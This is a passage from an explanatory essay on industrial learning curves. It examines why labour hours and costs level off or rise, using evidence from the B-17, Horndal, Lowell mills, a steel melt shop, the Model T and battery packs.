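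The customer may add work faster than the plant can learn to do it. The usual method for estimating a design change, which Boone describes from a training guide for cost estimators, gives the new work its own learning curve and adds it to the old one. Suppose an aircraft follows an 80% curve from 100 hours, and after every 100 aircraft the customer adds a task that takes 8 hours the first time. Each added task also follows an 80% curve. Hours jump at each change and then fall. The last aircraft in each batch shows the long-run pattern:

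| Aircraft | Original work (hours) | Added tasks (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.2 | 1.8 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 15.9 | 3.3 | 19.2 |
| 400 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 19.1 |
| 500 | 13.5 | 5.7 | 19.2 |

The total stays level from aircraft 300 to aircraft 500, although every task still gets 20% faster each time its own repetitions double. An estimator who took 19 hours as the plant's limit would be wrong, but a forecast of 19 hours for the next 100 aircraft could still be right if the customer kept adding work at the same pace.

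A change in the production rate can have a similar effect. While output rises, the plant hires people who are at the start of their own learning curves, as in Carr's example of the crews, and their slow work can cancel out the experienced workers' gains. Hours can also change for reasons that do not appear in the vehicle's own record. If the plant wins an order for another vehicle on the same line, managers may transfer skilled people to it, or the shared tasks may give everyone extra practice.

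McCarthy adds another form of turnover, which American plants call bumping. When a company shrinks, workers with long service may take over the jobs of newer colleagues instead of leaving. The company keeps its most experienced people but moves them to work they may never have done. Hours can then stop falling or even rise, although average length of service has gone up.

A false plateau is more likely at a low production rate. A plant that makes 20 vehicles a day reaches unit 201 in about ten working days, when little else will have changed. At one a day it takes most of a year, long enough for design changes and staff departures to affect labor hours before repetition alone has stopped reducing them. McCarthy advises estimators to ask personnel staff about turnover, engineers about changes in tools and scope, and managers about other products in the plant. An estimator can learn more about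 a level stretch from the dates of those events than from another statistical test.

### Organisational forgetting

In these examples the plant keeps what it has learned. In organisational forgetting, it loses some of that knowledge when workers leave, production is interrupted or the product changes. Estimators have long allowed for forgetting after a break in production, but their rules are not always clear about what the plant loses.

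According to Boone, the guide for estimators defines a 50% loss of learning as the loss of half the cost reduction so far. On an 80% curve where the first unit takes 100 hours, unit 100 takes 22.7 hours. If a production break then erases half the reduction, the next unit takes 61 hours, about the same as unit 5. If the plant instead loses half its experience, the next unit takes 28 hours, the same as unit 50. Two estimators who both assume a 50% loss could therefore differ by more than a factor of two on the hours for the first aircraft after the break.

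Forgetting can also go on continuously while the plant is running. Economists model this by replacing cumulative output with a stock of experience that shrinks a little each month and grows with each unit made. If a plant keeps a share r of its experience each month and makes q units a month, the stock settles at

q/(1 − r)

If a plant builds 10 aircraft a month and loses 4% of its stock of experience each month, the stock settles at the equivalent of 250 aircraft, where gains and losses balance, as in Novikov's model of forgetting. On an 80% curve starting at 100 hours for the first aircraft, the plant then stays at 16.9 hours per aircraft. If it halves its output, the stock shrinks towards 125 and hours rise towards 21.1, an increase of a quarter. The same formula therefore produces a rise in hours at the end of a programme without an upturn term like Knecht's.

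The best-known study of forgetting in aircraft production is *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) by the economist Lanier Benkard, who examined the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Labour per aircraft fell steeply at first and later rose again, which Wright's formula does not allow for. Benkard found that the data fitted a model in which experience fades over time and only part of it carries over from one version of the aircraft to the next. A new version can make old experience less useful even if no one forgets it, and this looks the same as forgetting in the labour data.

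Estimates of how fast plants lose knowledge vary widely. Mishina cites an estimate that wartime Liberty ship yards kept only 3.2% of their knowledge after a year. That is a loss of about a quarter every month, so a yard's stock of knowledge could never exceed about four months' output, and every yard would plateau within a year or so of steady production. Mishina asks who could forget so much so quickly.

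### The B-17 at Boeing's Plant No. 2

Mishina tested these ideas on the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built at its Plant No. 2 in Seattle during the Second World War. The first five aircraft of the mass-produced version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. Monthly output had peaked at 362 aircraft that March, and Boeing then began converting the plant to the larger B-29. In December it delivered 100 B-17s at an average of 21,357 hours, 39% more than in August.

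A straight line fitted to the whole record gives a saving of about 28% per doubling of cumulative output. The fit looks good, but its errors follow a clear pattern in 1944 because the line can only fall as cumulative output grows.

The obvious causes do not easily explain the long fall in hours. The customer's 1,549 engineering changes across the three mass-produced versions, mostly to add armament, were making the aircraft more complex. Boeing had nearly all its machines and tools in place by the end of 1942. The workforce was also becoming less experienced. Skilled men enlisted or became supervisors, and the number of women in the plant grew from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. When the plant reached its best performance, most of its workers had been in a factory for a year or two.

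Mishina concluded that the know-how lay in how the plant organised its work. Boeing had planned for 75 aircraft a month and could build 362 in the same space only by moving each one through faster. Managers split the aircraft into smaller and smaller sections so that more people could work on it at once, tightened control of parts deliveries and reduced the errors that made parts fit badly. The average time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. People therefore spent less of their day waiting, moving parts and correcting mistakes.

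On this account, the rise in late 1944 may not reflect lost knowledge. Mishina's preferred equation explains hours mainly by the current rate of output and the highest rate the plant had ever reached. The effect of current output is reversible, so hours rise when output falls. By his estimate, a drop from 362 aircraft a month to 100 would raise hours by about 41%. This roughly matches the recorded 39%, though the comparison is inexact because August was already past the peak.

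Forgetting would have had to be very fast to produce the same rise in hours. On the straight line through the record, a 39% increase means that the plant would have had to lose half its effective experience in four months, while it was still delivering at least 100 bombers in December. Even if new aircraft had added nothing to that experience, the plant would have had to lose 16% of it each month. Earlier in the war, the plant had replaced a large part of its workforce without any such setback.

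The evidence for Mishina's explanation is weaker than the close fit suggests. During the first 31 months, the current production rate and the highest rate to date rose almost together, so only data from the last nine months can separate their effects. In those months the plant was converting to the B-29, and Mishina accepts that the resulting confusion may have cancelled out continuing learning. Staff who left to help start B-29 production elsewhere may also have taken know-how with them.

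His equation also implies that hours level off whenever output stays constant, even if the plant builds thousands more aircraft. The B-17 record cannot show such a plateau, because output at Plant No. 2 rose steadily to its peak and then fell.

Mishina expects a different kind of plateau when engineers design a process for high volume from the start. Ford built a plant at Willow Run, Michigan, to make the B-24 bomber with the fixed tooling and moving lines of a car factory. Much of the knowledge needed to make the aircraft was built into the tools before production began. Hours would fall as the staff solved the starting problems, then level off once the plant worked as its engineers had planned. The starting problems lasted so long that the war ended before Willow Run reached peak capacity.

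## Plants that kept the same equipment for years

Aircraft plants changed their designs, layouts and crews too often to show what happens when a factory keeps making one product with the same machines. Economists have described several such factories that kept improving for ten years or more. They call this the Horndal effect, after a Swedish steelworks, and it is the main evidence against the view that improvement under fixed conditions runs out soon after start-up. However, later researchers found changes in nearly every case, so it is hard to establish what stayed fixed.

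### Horndal

In 1961 the Swedish economist Erik Lundberg reported that productivity at the Horndal works had risen by an average of 2% a year between 1935 and 1950 without significant capital investment. Arrow attributed the rise to learning from experience. Hendel and Spiegel (2014) report in *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity* that Mats Genberg later re-examined the years 1927 to 1952 in an unpublished study and credited small modifications to the equipment, changes in organisation and greater effort by workers.

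A rise of 2% a year comes to 35% over 15 years, but this average doesn't show whether the yearly gains shrank, as they would on an ordinary learning curve. On an 80% curve with constant yearly output, a plant that had been producing for ten years in 1935 would have gained 34% by 1950, while one that had been producing for fifty years would have gained only 9%. Repetition could therefore account for almost all of the 35% gain at a fairly new plant, but only about a quarter of it at an old one.

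Genberg's three causes also differ in how long they could last. Workers can increase their effort only so far, so that gain must end. Managers can keep reorganising, and engineers can keep altering machines, for as long as they find worthwhile changes.

Genberg's explanation is compatible with Lundberg's observation that the owners invested little, because a cheap change to the one machine that holds up all the others can raise output by far more than its cost suggests. The formula economists normally use misses this effect because it measures equipment by its cost. In that formula, output per worker rises with capital per worker to a power of about 0.3, so a 35% gain would take 2.7 times as much equipment per worker, an increase Lundberg would surely have noticed.

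### Cotton mills in Lowell

David (1973), in *The Horndal Effect in Lowell, 1834-1856*, found a similar rise at a textile mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, and also attributed it to experience. Leunig (2003), in *Piece rates and learning*, recounts that early historians thought productivity in the New England mills had fallen as immigrants replaced the educated daughters of local farmers. Lance Davis and Louis Stettler then showed that it had risen, and credited better machinery, such as belt drives in place of gears. David argued that how long workers stayed mattered more than their schooling. The Irish immigrants stayed longer than the farmers' daughters they replaced.

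David attributes the gain to a change in who works at the mill, so it ends once the new workforce has settled in and average experience stops rising. How much a mill can gain this way depends on how long each worker keeps improving, which Leunig measured at another Massachusetts firm, Lyman Mills, from 1903 to 1912. He collected more than 14,000 weekly payroll entries for women and men who tended ring-spinning machines. The firm paid by the piece, so their earnings tracked their output. After adjusting for changes in pay rates, Leunig found that output per hour rose by about a third over a spinner's first two years, with no significant learning after that.

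He also checked whether output rose only because slow workers left, which Crossman's comparison of cigar makers had not ruled out. He grouped the spinners by how long they eventually stayed and looked at each group only during the period before anyone in it left. Output rose within every group, and those who stayed longest had not started out better than the rest. Of the 27 spinners who stayed at least two years, 21 clearly improved with experience and six did not.

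If Lowell workers learned at a similar pace, a mill that went from having only beginners to having only veterans would have raised its productivity by a third. A real mill would have gained less because it always had some of each. The comparison is rough, since the two cases are some sixty years apart and involve different jobs, but it suggests that longer service alone could not have raised productivity year after year for two decades.

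*Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen, 2003) proposed a way for experience to have a larger effect. In 1842 the Lowell firms began assigning each weaver three looms instead of two. If the looms stop no more often than before, labour per yard of cloth falls by a third, but a chart of output per loom would show only a plateau because each loom's output is unchanged.

This also explains a disagreement that Leunig describes. Pamela Nickless had found that capital per worker was rising, which seemed to count against learning. On Bessen's account, capital per worker rose because weavers had learned to mind more machines. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen 2008) uses an engineering model of nineteenth-century weaving to attribute almost all the growth in labour productivity to labour-saving technical change. It attributes much of that change to weavers' new knowledge and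 skills, and the rest to inventions.

However, the firms had to choose to use this learning. Bessen found that the changes would not have been profitable before 1842. Assigning three looms to each weaver made sense only when firms could hire people who stayed long enough to justify the cost of training them. Weavers had apparently been able to learn more than their employers thought worth teaching.

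*The Horndal Effect in Early U.S. Manufacturing* (Lazonick and Brush, 1985) offers another explanation, but later writers disagree about what it is. Hendel and Spiegel take the paper to credit social factors and better relations between managers and workers, while Leunig cites it as confirming that experience raised productivity. The two readings need not conflict, because experienced workers may produce more only where they have a reason to use what they know. But they imply different limits, since experience on a given job stops helping after a couple of years, while nobody has shown how long better relations can keep raising output.

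### One furnace for twelve years

Arguments about Lowell and Horndal rest on old records that leave out much of what the owners changed. Hendel and Spiegel had far better data on a steel mini-mill. They studied its melt shop, where an electric furnace melts scrap and a casting machine forms the steel into billets, bars that the company rolls into reinforcing rods for concrete. From January 1997 to September 2008, the shop made only billets, in a furnace of unchanged size. Almost no workers left, and the shop operated around the clock in three shifts.

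Output still nearly doubled, from an average of 321 tons a day in 1997 to 613 in the first nine months of 2008. To find the source of the gain, Hendel and Spiegel wrote daily output as the product of three numbers: utilisation, which is the share of all hours in which the plant was running; the number of heats, or batches of steel, completed per 24 hours of running; and the tons of billets produced per heat.

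| | 1997 | January–September 2008 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 78.4% | 96.0% | 22.5% |
| Heats per full day of running | 17.3 | 23.7 | 37% |
| Tons of billets per heat | 23.6 | 26.9 | 13.9% |
| Tons of billets per day | 321 | 613 | 91% |

The increases multiply to 1.91 (1.225 × 1.37 × 1.139). On a logarithmic scale, faster heats account for about half the growth, higher utilisation for nearly a third and larger heats for a fifth.

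A cut in planned maintenance time accounted for about two thirds of the rise in utilisation, or 12 percentage points. In 1997 the shop stopped for maintenance one day a week, which is 14% of all hours. Later it stopped for about eight hours every two weeks, or 2.4%. Managers also let workers decide how to deal with breakdowns, whereas under the previous owner they had tended to ask the chief executive.

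Over the period the company spent about $25 million on the shop, or about 3% of the value of the billets it made. Hendel and Spiegel wanted to find out what caused the growth in output but lacked a full list of the projects, so they treated long shutdowns as likely dates of investment and estimated how much output jumped or dropped after each. The significant changes added up to a gain of 44 tons a day, or 15% of the total gain of 292.

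They analysed an incentive scheme in the same way. From June 2001 every worker received a bonus on days when the shop's output per hour passed a set threshold. Introducing the scheme had no significant effect on output, but the steps in output after managers raised the thresholds in 2003 and 2005 totalled 53 tons, or 18%. Managers said the scheme made workers "run rather than walk" and led teams to push out their weakest members. Heats became faster, but utilisation fell slightly, perhaps because faster work broke more equipment.

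Two thirds of the increase in tonnage remained unexplained. Hendel and Spiegel preferred to measure the increase in value added, which is the value of the billets minus the cost of scrap, energy and other materials, all at constant prices. Value added rose by 64%, and the unexplained part of that rise equals 3.06% a year. Since tonnage rose by 91%, the shop must have used more materials or energy per ton than before, which accounts for part of its extra speed.

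The split between explained and unexplained growth is less certain than these percentages suggest. The 15% for investment includes a drop of 51 tons a day after a shutdown in August 1999. Investment would not normally lower output, so the shutdown may have been unrelated to it. Without that drop, investment accounts for 33% of the gain and the unexplained share falls to about half. The method also counts only the immediate change in output after an investment. If a new transformer raises output gradually, as workers find out how hard they can push it, the later gains count as unexplained. Both changes to the bonus thresholds came within three months of a new transformer, so the 18% for incentives may include some delayed gains from equipment.

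The estimates suggest that about four fifths of the unexplained growth came in the first four and a half years. Output reached about 470 tons a day by mid-2001, and the effects of the investment steps until then cancelled out. Output then rose by about another 145 tons a day, of which the significant investment steps account for 106. But the later estimates use nine separate steps in seven years, and with that many steps, a gradual rise can be wrongly attributed to investment, so the later unexplained growth may be understated.

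Hendel and Spiegel think the unexplained growth came from "tweaking", or learning by experiment. They infer this, without having observed it, from the gradual rise in output and from what managers told them, and managers may be inclined to credit their own trial and error. The account is plausible because running a furnace involves many trade-offs. A thicker heat-resistant lining lasts for more heats but leaves less room for scrap. A longer electric arc melts the scrap faster but wears out the lining. More scrap per heat yields more steel but makes it likelier that an electrode will break and halt the melt. The best settings differ from shop to shop, even with identical equipment, so each shop has to find its own. Experiments can also go wrong, and one early attempt to change how the shop loaded its scrap ended in an accident.

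They also tested whether cumulative output could explain the growth. Once they allowed for a steady trend over time, cumulative output had no significant effect on output or any of its three components. They concluded that learning does not follow automatically from production.

The test is too weak to support that conclusion alone. The estimated exponent was 0.23 with a standard error of about 0.5, and an 80% learning curve has an exponent of 0.32. The data are consistent with anything from no learning from repetition to a good deal of it. Cumulative output and time rose together so smoothly that their effects are hard to separate statistically. Hendel and Spiegel also counted experience from January 1997, as if the shop had been new, although the company had bought it several years earlier.

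A rough calculation gives a better reason to doubt that repetition caused the 91% rise in output per day. The shop made about 2 million tons during the study. If it had made 1.2 million tons before 1997, which is ten years' output at the 1997 rate, its cumulative output grew 2.7-fold. On the 90% curve typical of machine-paced work, that would have raised output per day by 17%. A 91% rise would have required a 64% curve, far steeper than any reported for such work.

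### Bottlenecks in oil refineries

Catalytic cracking units in oil refineries also outgrew their rated capacity. According to *Profit from the Learning Curve*, the world's units had a combined design capacity of 1.2 million barrels a day in 1951 but were processing as much as 1.6 million, a third more. The gains slowed as units aged, partly because of how engineers design them.

Engineers build safety margins into the equipment they consider critical, so that a unit is sure to reach its design capacity. Operators soon learn to use those margins. Equipment without a margin then limits the whole unit, and replacing it can bring a marked improvement. Part of the gain over design capacity therefore reflects how cautious the designers were.

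Suppose a unit has five stages that can handle 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 thousand barrels a day, so the whole unit can process only 100 thousand. Enlarging the smallest stage raises that to 110 thousand. The refinery has to enlarge two stages to reach 120 thousand, three to reach 130 thousand and four to reach 140 thousand. Each further 10,000 barrels takes more work than the last, even if the engineers are as inventive as ever. Refiners will keep removing bottlenecks as long as demand justifies the expense, so the slowdown depends on the price of petrol as well as on the equipment.

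Some of the gains in refineries came from shorter stoppages, as they did in the melt shop. Over ten years, staff at a refinery in Whiting more than halved the time they needed to restart a cracking unit after repairs. Hendel and Spiegel cite a similar case outside manufacturing. Bruce Tether and Stan Metcalfe found that the capacity of Heathrow airport's runways grew by 14% during the 1990s with no change to the runways, although experts had seen no room for growth. Tether and Metcalfe credited continuing cooperation between teams that specialise in different tasks.

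### The Liberty ships

Cracking units have a published design capacity, so it is clear that the equipment produced more than its builders had planned. Economists who studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, had no such figure. Labour per ship fell quickly, and for decades they treated the yards as a leading example of learning by doing.

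Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, disputed this, attributing virtually all of the rise in labour productivity to growth in capital, a decline in quality, and changes in production technology and capacity use. The version he published in 2001 was more cautious. As Hendel and Spiegel summarise it, massive capital improvements missing from earlier data explained a large part of the gain.

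Thompson measured quality by how often the ships' hulls fractured. As the yards built faster and with less labour, their ships fractured more often. If a yard saves hours by building weaker ships, an analyst who counts ships without measuring their quality will record the saving as learning.

Leaving capital out of the analysis can also distort the shape of a learning curve. If a yard adds cranes and welding equipment during its first year and then stops, hours per ship will fall steeply and level off. An analyst who assumes the equipment never changed may conclude from the plateau that the workers have nothing left to learn. With the formula used above for Horndal, doubling the equipment per worker raises output per worker by 23%, and quadrupling it by 52%.

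Economists have also revised their view of how much the yards forgot. Mishina doubted the estimate that yards kept only 3.2% of their knowledge after a year, and *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) gives good reason for that doubt. Thompson used records from the US National Archives to allow for changes in the mix of ships that each yard built. He estimated much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and the true amount may well be zero. Some of the earlier estimates may have mistaken a switch to another type of ship for forgetting. If the yards forgot little, forgetting cannot have made them level off.

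### Repetition and the slowing of gains

None of these cases shows that repetition alone can sustain improvement for many years, because people changed something in each of them. At Lowell they changed the number of looms per weaver, in the melt shop the maintenance schedule and the bonus, and in the refineries the equipment that limited the rest. The case closest to pure repetition is Leunig's spinners, whose gains ended after two years. This evidence is consistent with Young's bounded learning, which covers only what producers learn while making things, but it contradicts a forecast that hours will stop falling because the machines are old.

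Improvement slowed in most of these plants without clearly stopping. In the melt shop, daily output grew by 2.7 tons each month until mid-2001, equivalent to 10% of the 1997 level every year. Over the next two and a half years it grew by about 1.8 tons each month, or between 4% and 5% a year. Much of the slowdown came from utilisation, which had reached 96% by 2008 and cannot exceed 100%, so the shop could gain only another 4% that way. Heats per day were also rising more slowly, but tons per heat did not begin to rise steadily until about 2003 and were still rising in 2008.

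Hendel and Spiegel ended their analysis in September 2008 because the financial crisis led the shop to run below full capacity for the first time since at least 1997. Their data therefore can't show whether the shop would have reached a plateau. The 15-year average for the Horndal steelworks can't show whether it reached one either.

Economists probably also hear more about plants that improve on old equipment than about plants that stagnate on it, because unexplained gains attract more research. The same melt shop could once have served as an example of stagnation. Its chief executive told Hendel and Spiegel that production changed little between the company's purchase of the shop and 1997, while the new managers were learning to run it and repairing relations with the workforce. An observer in 1996 might reasonably have thought the furnace's capacity was 320 tons a day, about half of what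 it produced in 2008.

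## Mature products and whole industries

The steel melt shop could keep improving for twelve years partly because builders kept buying the same reinforcing rods. Makers of consumer goods cannot count on that, since buyers may turn to something else while costs are still falling. The best-known case is the Ford Model T, from which two articles drew opposite lessons. Hirschmann used it in 1964 to show that costs keep falling as long as managers insist on it, while William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne used it in 1974 to show how a firm can be harmed by pursuing lower costs for too long.

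### The price of a Model T

Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, began mass production in 1913 and stopped making the car in 1927, according to *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025). Henry Ford's policy was to cut the price enough to attract more buyers, then look for savings that made the new price profitable. Hirschmann's *Profit from the Learning Curve* gives the car's price as $950 in 1910 and $270 in 1926, by which time Ford had made 15 million. The later price was about $200 in 1910 dollars. A straight line between these points on logarithmic axes gives an 86% curve.

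A straight line fits any two points, so this one cannot show whether the curve bent between them. An 80% curve that stopped falling at about 1.6 million cars, a total Ford reached around 1917, would join the same two points. Other prices rule out a plateau that early. Ford gives prices of $600 for 1912, $360 for 1916 and $260 for the last cars in 1927. The general price level was higher in 1927 than in 1916, so the real price fell by even more.

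IEEE Spectrum reports that the runabout, the most popular version, already sold for $260 in 1925, so the price seems not to have changed in the last two years of the record. According to *Cost and Production of Ford Vehicles, 1908-1924*, Ford was making about 2 million cars a year by then. At that rate, cumulative output would have grown from roughly 11 million to 15 million over those two years. On an 86% curve, that growth should have cut the price by about 6%, or $17. Ford could have kept a saving of that size as profit, so the level price is weak evidence of a plateau in cost.

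Abernathy and Wayne did not dispute the curve. Commoncog's *Ford*, a business case study that lists their article among its sources, gives Ford's average list price in 1958 dollars as $3,300 in 1909 and $950 in 1922. Annual output rose from 18,000 cars to 1.3 million over the same period. If Ford had built between 5 and 8 million cars by 1922, those prices imply a learning curve of 86% or 87%, almost the same as Hirschmann's.

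### The change to the Model A

The two articles differ on how the falling price affected the company. According to AcaWiki's *Limits of the learning curve*, a summary of the 1974 article, Abernathy and Wayne argued that a firm that concentrates on cutting costs becomes less able to change its product or respond to competitors who change theirs. Ford had fitted its factories so closely to one design that it needed a year to retool for the next car, the Model A. Abernathy and Wayne also supported their argument with shorter examples from aircraft and computers.

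The Model T had 55% of the market in 1921, according to Commoncog. Competitors then matched its low price and offered better designs and a choice of colours. Chevrolet had a smooth three-speed gearbox by the mid-1920s, while the Model T kept its old transmission. Ford built the last Model T in June 1927. By this account, the car's learning curve ended because people stopped wanting it, whether or not Ford could still have made it more cheaply.

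The change was expensive. TIME (1929) estimated from the company's filings in Massachusetts that Ford lost about $42 million in 1927 and $72 million in 1928. Commoncog puts the 1927 loss at $65 million. Even with the higher figure, the two years' losses come to about $9 for each Model T ever made, which is small compared with the hundreds of dollars by which the price had fallen. This leaves out the profits Ford might have earned with a newer car and any customers it lost for good. Chevrolet made more cars than Ford in 1928, but by March 1929 Ford was ahead again, making about 180,000 a month against Chevrolet's 140,000.

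It is also unclear how much of the rigidity came from the factory itself. *Rethinking the assembly line* (Wilson and McKinlay, 2010) used more detailed company data than earlier historians had and found that managers ran the line less rigidly than people had thought. Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* describes how engineers spent 11 months working out how to press a crankcase from sheet steel, then made more and more parts that way. Ford's staff could evidently change a part when doing so saved money. But when they built an updated car as a surprise for Henry Ford, he kicked in its windshield. A different owner with the same factories might have replaced the Model T years earlier and paid less for the switch.

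Later research gives Abernathy and Wayne's general argument some support outside the car industry. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman followed patents and quality-management certification in the paint and photography industries for 20 years. Adler, Benner and colleagues report in *Perspectives on the productivity dilemma* that firms that did more to standardise their processes produced more innovations that built on what they already knew, and that these made up a larger share of their total. In photography, such firms also produced fewer innovations that departed from existing knowledge. This evidence is a correlation, so a shortage of new ideas may have led firms to standardise, rather than the reverse. Adler and colleagues also cite a natural experiment that is less open to that objection. An employer assigned industrial engineers at random to quality-management training, and those who were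 trained became more efficient but less creative. The difference lasted for three years.

Other contributors to the same article cite Toyota as a counterexample, since it has long combined standardised work with frequent changes to its processes and products. Specialisation may therefore make it harder, but not impossible, to change products.

### Cost histories of many technologies

One car cannot show how often curves flatten, so researchers have compared cost records for many technologies at once. The best-known collection, which Nagy and colleagues analysed in 2013, covers 62 products. Pueyo reports that two simple formulas fitted better than several alternatives. One was Wright's, and the other was Moore's rule, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year whatever the output:

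c = a·e^(−ht)

Here t is time in years and h is the yearly rate of decline. Wright's formula did slightly better. If flattening were strong and common, formulas without a bend would probably do worse.

The two formulas are hard to tell apart while an industry is growing steadily. If cumulative output Q grows by a constant percentage each year, Q^(−b) falls by a constant percentage each year, as cost does under Moore's rule. The formulas give different forecasts only when growth slows, which is when an industry is likely to be mature. Moore's rule then predicts that cost will keep falling as fast as before, while Wright's predicts that the yearly decline will shrink.

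Some economists, including William Nordhaus, combine the two:

c = a·Q^(−b)·e^(−ht)

Nordhaus estimated from American data that h is typically about 0.01, so cost falls by about 1% a year even without further production. In the combined formula, cost can therefore keep falling along a straight line after learning from repetition has stopped. Suppose repetition cuts cost by 20% per doubling and cumulative output grows by 10% a year. A doubling then takes about seven years, during which time alone cuts cost by a further 7%, so the industry appears to follow a 74% curve. Now suppose annual output levels off when cumulative output equals 30 years of production at that rate. The next doubling takes 30 years, and time alone cuts cost by 26%, so if the industry stays on its 74% curve, repetition is contributing nothing.

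Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018) note in *Wright meets Markowitz* that many technologies show no fall in cost, and that the effect of experience is far less evident in mature technologies because they have already accumulated so much of it. An unbroken Wright curve would produce the same pattern in mature technologies, so this doesn't show that their curves have bent. Minerals and fossil fuels are a clearer case of a flat curve, with an exponent close to zero over the long run. Mining companies may still be learning, but they usually work the richest and most accessible deposits first, so better methods may only offset the growing difficulty of the next deposit.

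### S-shaped curves and rising costs in energy

Forecasters of energy costs often need to extend a record far beyond its last point, and a straight line can mislead them about both early and late costs. Ouassou and colleagues point out that a learning curve applies only once a technology is on the market. Before that, costs may stay level or even rise as developers find problems, so some forecasters hold cost constant until production reaches a threshold. Later, slowly improving components can flatten the curve again. The resulting S-shape resembles the one Carr described for aircraft, but it applies to a whole industry.

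The early flat part can make learning look slower than it is and lead forecasters to overestimate future costs, whereas a late one can lead them to underestimate. Suppose a technology costs $100 per unit for its first 100 units, then follows an 80% curve. At unit 10,000 it costs about $23. A forecaster who draws a line from the first unit to that point will find an 89% curve and expect a cost of about $11 at unit 1,000,000. If the 80% curve continues, the cost will be about $5.

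An industry can also improve by drawing on the experience of other industries. Ouassou and colleagues attribute much of the historical improvement in solar panels to methods from the semiconductor industry. A learning curve based only on the number of solar panels produced may fit well, but its slope partly reflects research on computer chips. If chip makers stopped developing methods that suit panels, the solar curve could flatten even if solar manufacturers still learned as much from each panel.

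Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology whose costs rose with experience. In the United States and France, later reactors generally cost more per kilowatt to build than earlier ones, even after inflation. Ouassou and colleagues list more expensive raw materials and stricter safety regulations among the causes of rising energy costs. Such rules can hide substantial learning. Suppose each doubling in the number of reactors cuts the cost of a given design by 10%, while new rules and more complex designs add 25% to the work. Costs then rise by 12.5% per doubling (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125), even though builders are getting better at building any one design.

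One could just as easily use this argument to explain away a failure to learn. A fair test would compare successive reactors of the same design and separate the cost of new requirements from the cost of repeated work. If the repeated work also became more expensive, the new requirements alone could not explain the increase.

### Battery packs and the cost of materials

The most common reason to expect an industry's curve to reach a floor is the cost of materials. Makers of lithium-ion battery packs have to buy metals and other materials, and making more packs does not necessarily lower the prices of those materials. The minimum material cost per kilowatt-hour of storage is the kilograms needed of each material times its price per kilogram, added up over all materials. As assembly gets cheaper, total cost approaches this sum, just as De Jong's curve approaches its incompressible part.

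The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, an average of about 16% a year, according to Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives $139 for 2023 and $115 for 2024. The trade site EVMagz reports that BloombergNEF expected a further fall of only 3% in 2026, to $105, because of raw materials and tariffs.

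The slowdown looks like an approach to a floor, but a 3% fall could also fit an unbroken 80% curve if cumulative output grew by about 10% in the year. With 20% growth, the same curve would predict a fall of nearly 6%. That difference is too small to establish a bend from one year's forecast, particularly one that includes tariffs.

BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 price decline to excess manufacturing capacity, intense competition and a shift to lithium iron phosphate cells, which use no nickel or cobalt. Battery metals became more expensive that year, partly because the Democratic Republic of Congo limited cobalt exports, yet packs became cheaper. A price floor calculated from the metals in one type of battery can therefore be too high for batteries in general. If the materials in a nickel-and-cobalt pack cost $75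 per kilowatt-hour, for example, manufacturing experience could not bring that pack's cost below $75. But ESS News' *BNEF* reports that packs for stationary storage, a use in which iron phosphate is common, sold for an average of $70 in 2025.

Some minimum quantities follow from physics. An iron phosphate cell delivers about 3.2 volts, and each lithium atom that moves through it carries the charge of one electron. Storing a kilowatt-hour therefore takes at least 81 grams of lithium, or about 0.43 kilograms of lithium carbonate, the compound that refiners commonly sell. That much carbonate costs about $4 at $10 a kilogram and about $22 at $50, so its cost can change fivefold with the market even though the chemistry fixes the quantity. For other materials, such as the copper foil inside the cell, engineers can use thinner sheets, so the minimum quantity falls as they learn.

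Whether a cost counts as material also depends on who makes the part. A buyer records a purchased part as material, although much of its cost may be the supplier's labour and profit. According to Commoncog, Ford cut the average material cost of a Model T from $650 in 1909 to $150 in 1915, partly by making parts it had previously bought. Ford's own labour costs must have offset some of that saving, so total cost fell by less than material cost did. The rising share of materials that Asher reported for aircraft could likewise have included suppliers' work that could still be improved.

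Battery prices also show why price is a poor substitute for cost. Stationary packs became 45% cheaper in 2025. On an 80% curve, that would require cumulative output to grow more than sixfold within a year, so learning alone can hardly explain it. Makers with idle factories may have accepted lower profits. If so, prices could level off when demand catches up with capacity, even while manufacturing costs continue to fall. The average price of all packs also falls, without any maker improving, if buyers shift toward the cheaper stationary packs.

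### Products that leave the record

The iron phosphate cells that helped lower the average price in 2025 are a different product from the cells they replaced. Such substitutions are common in long industrial records. Pueyo notes that Nagy and colleagues pooled very different technologies that performed the same function into a single series. Pooling makes sense for forecasting the cost of the function, but it is hard to tell from a smooth pooled series whether any one product reached a plateau.

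Suppose an industry's first product costs $100 per unit after 1,000 units and $81 after 2,000, and never gets cheaper. A second product replaces it and brings the cost down to $66 by the industry's 8,000th unit, then also levels off. A third brings it to $53 by the 32,000th unit, and the cost stays there until the 64,000th. The industry as a whole has followed a 90% curve for six doublings, although all three products reached a plateau. In Young's theory, an economy needs such a succession of products to keep growing.

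In oil refining, the capacity of a catalytic cracking unit grew more slowly as the unit aged, but companies kept building better units. *Profit from the Learning Curve* estimates that a 1955 unit needed a third of the steel and a third of the investment, in constant dollars, of a 1942 unit with the same capacity. Hirschmann again joined two points and got an 80% curve. Construction prices had more than doubled in those 13 years, so the same capacity cost 73% as much in actual dollars, which gives a 94% curve. An analyst who did not adjust for inflation could have concluded that the industry had almost stopped improving.

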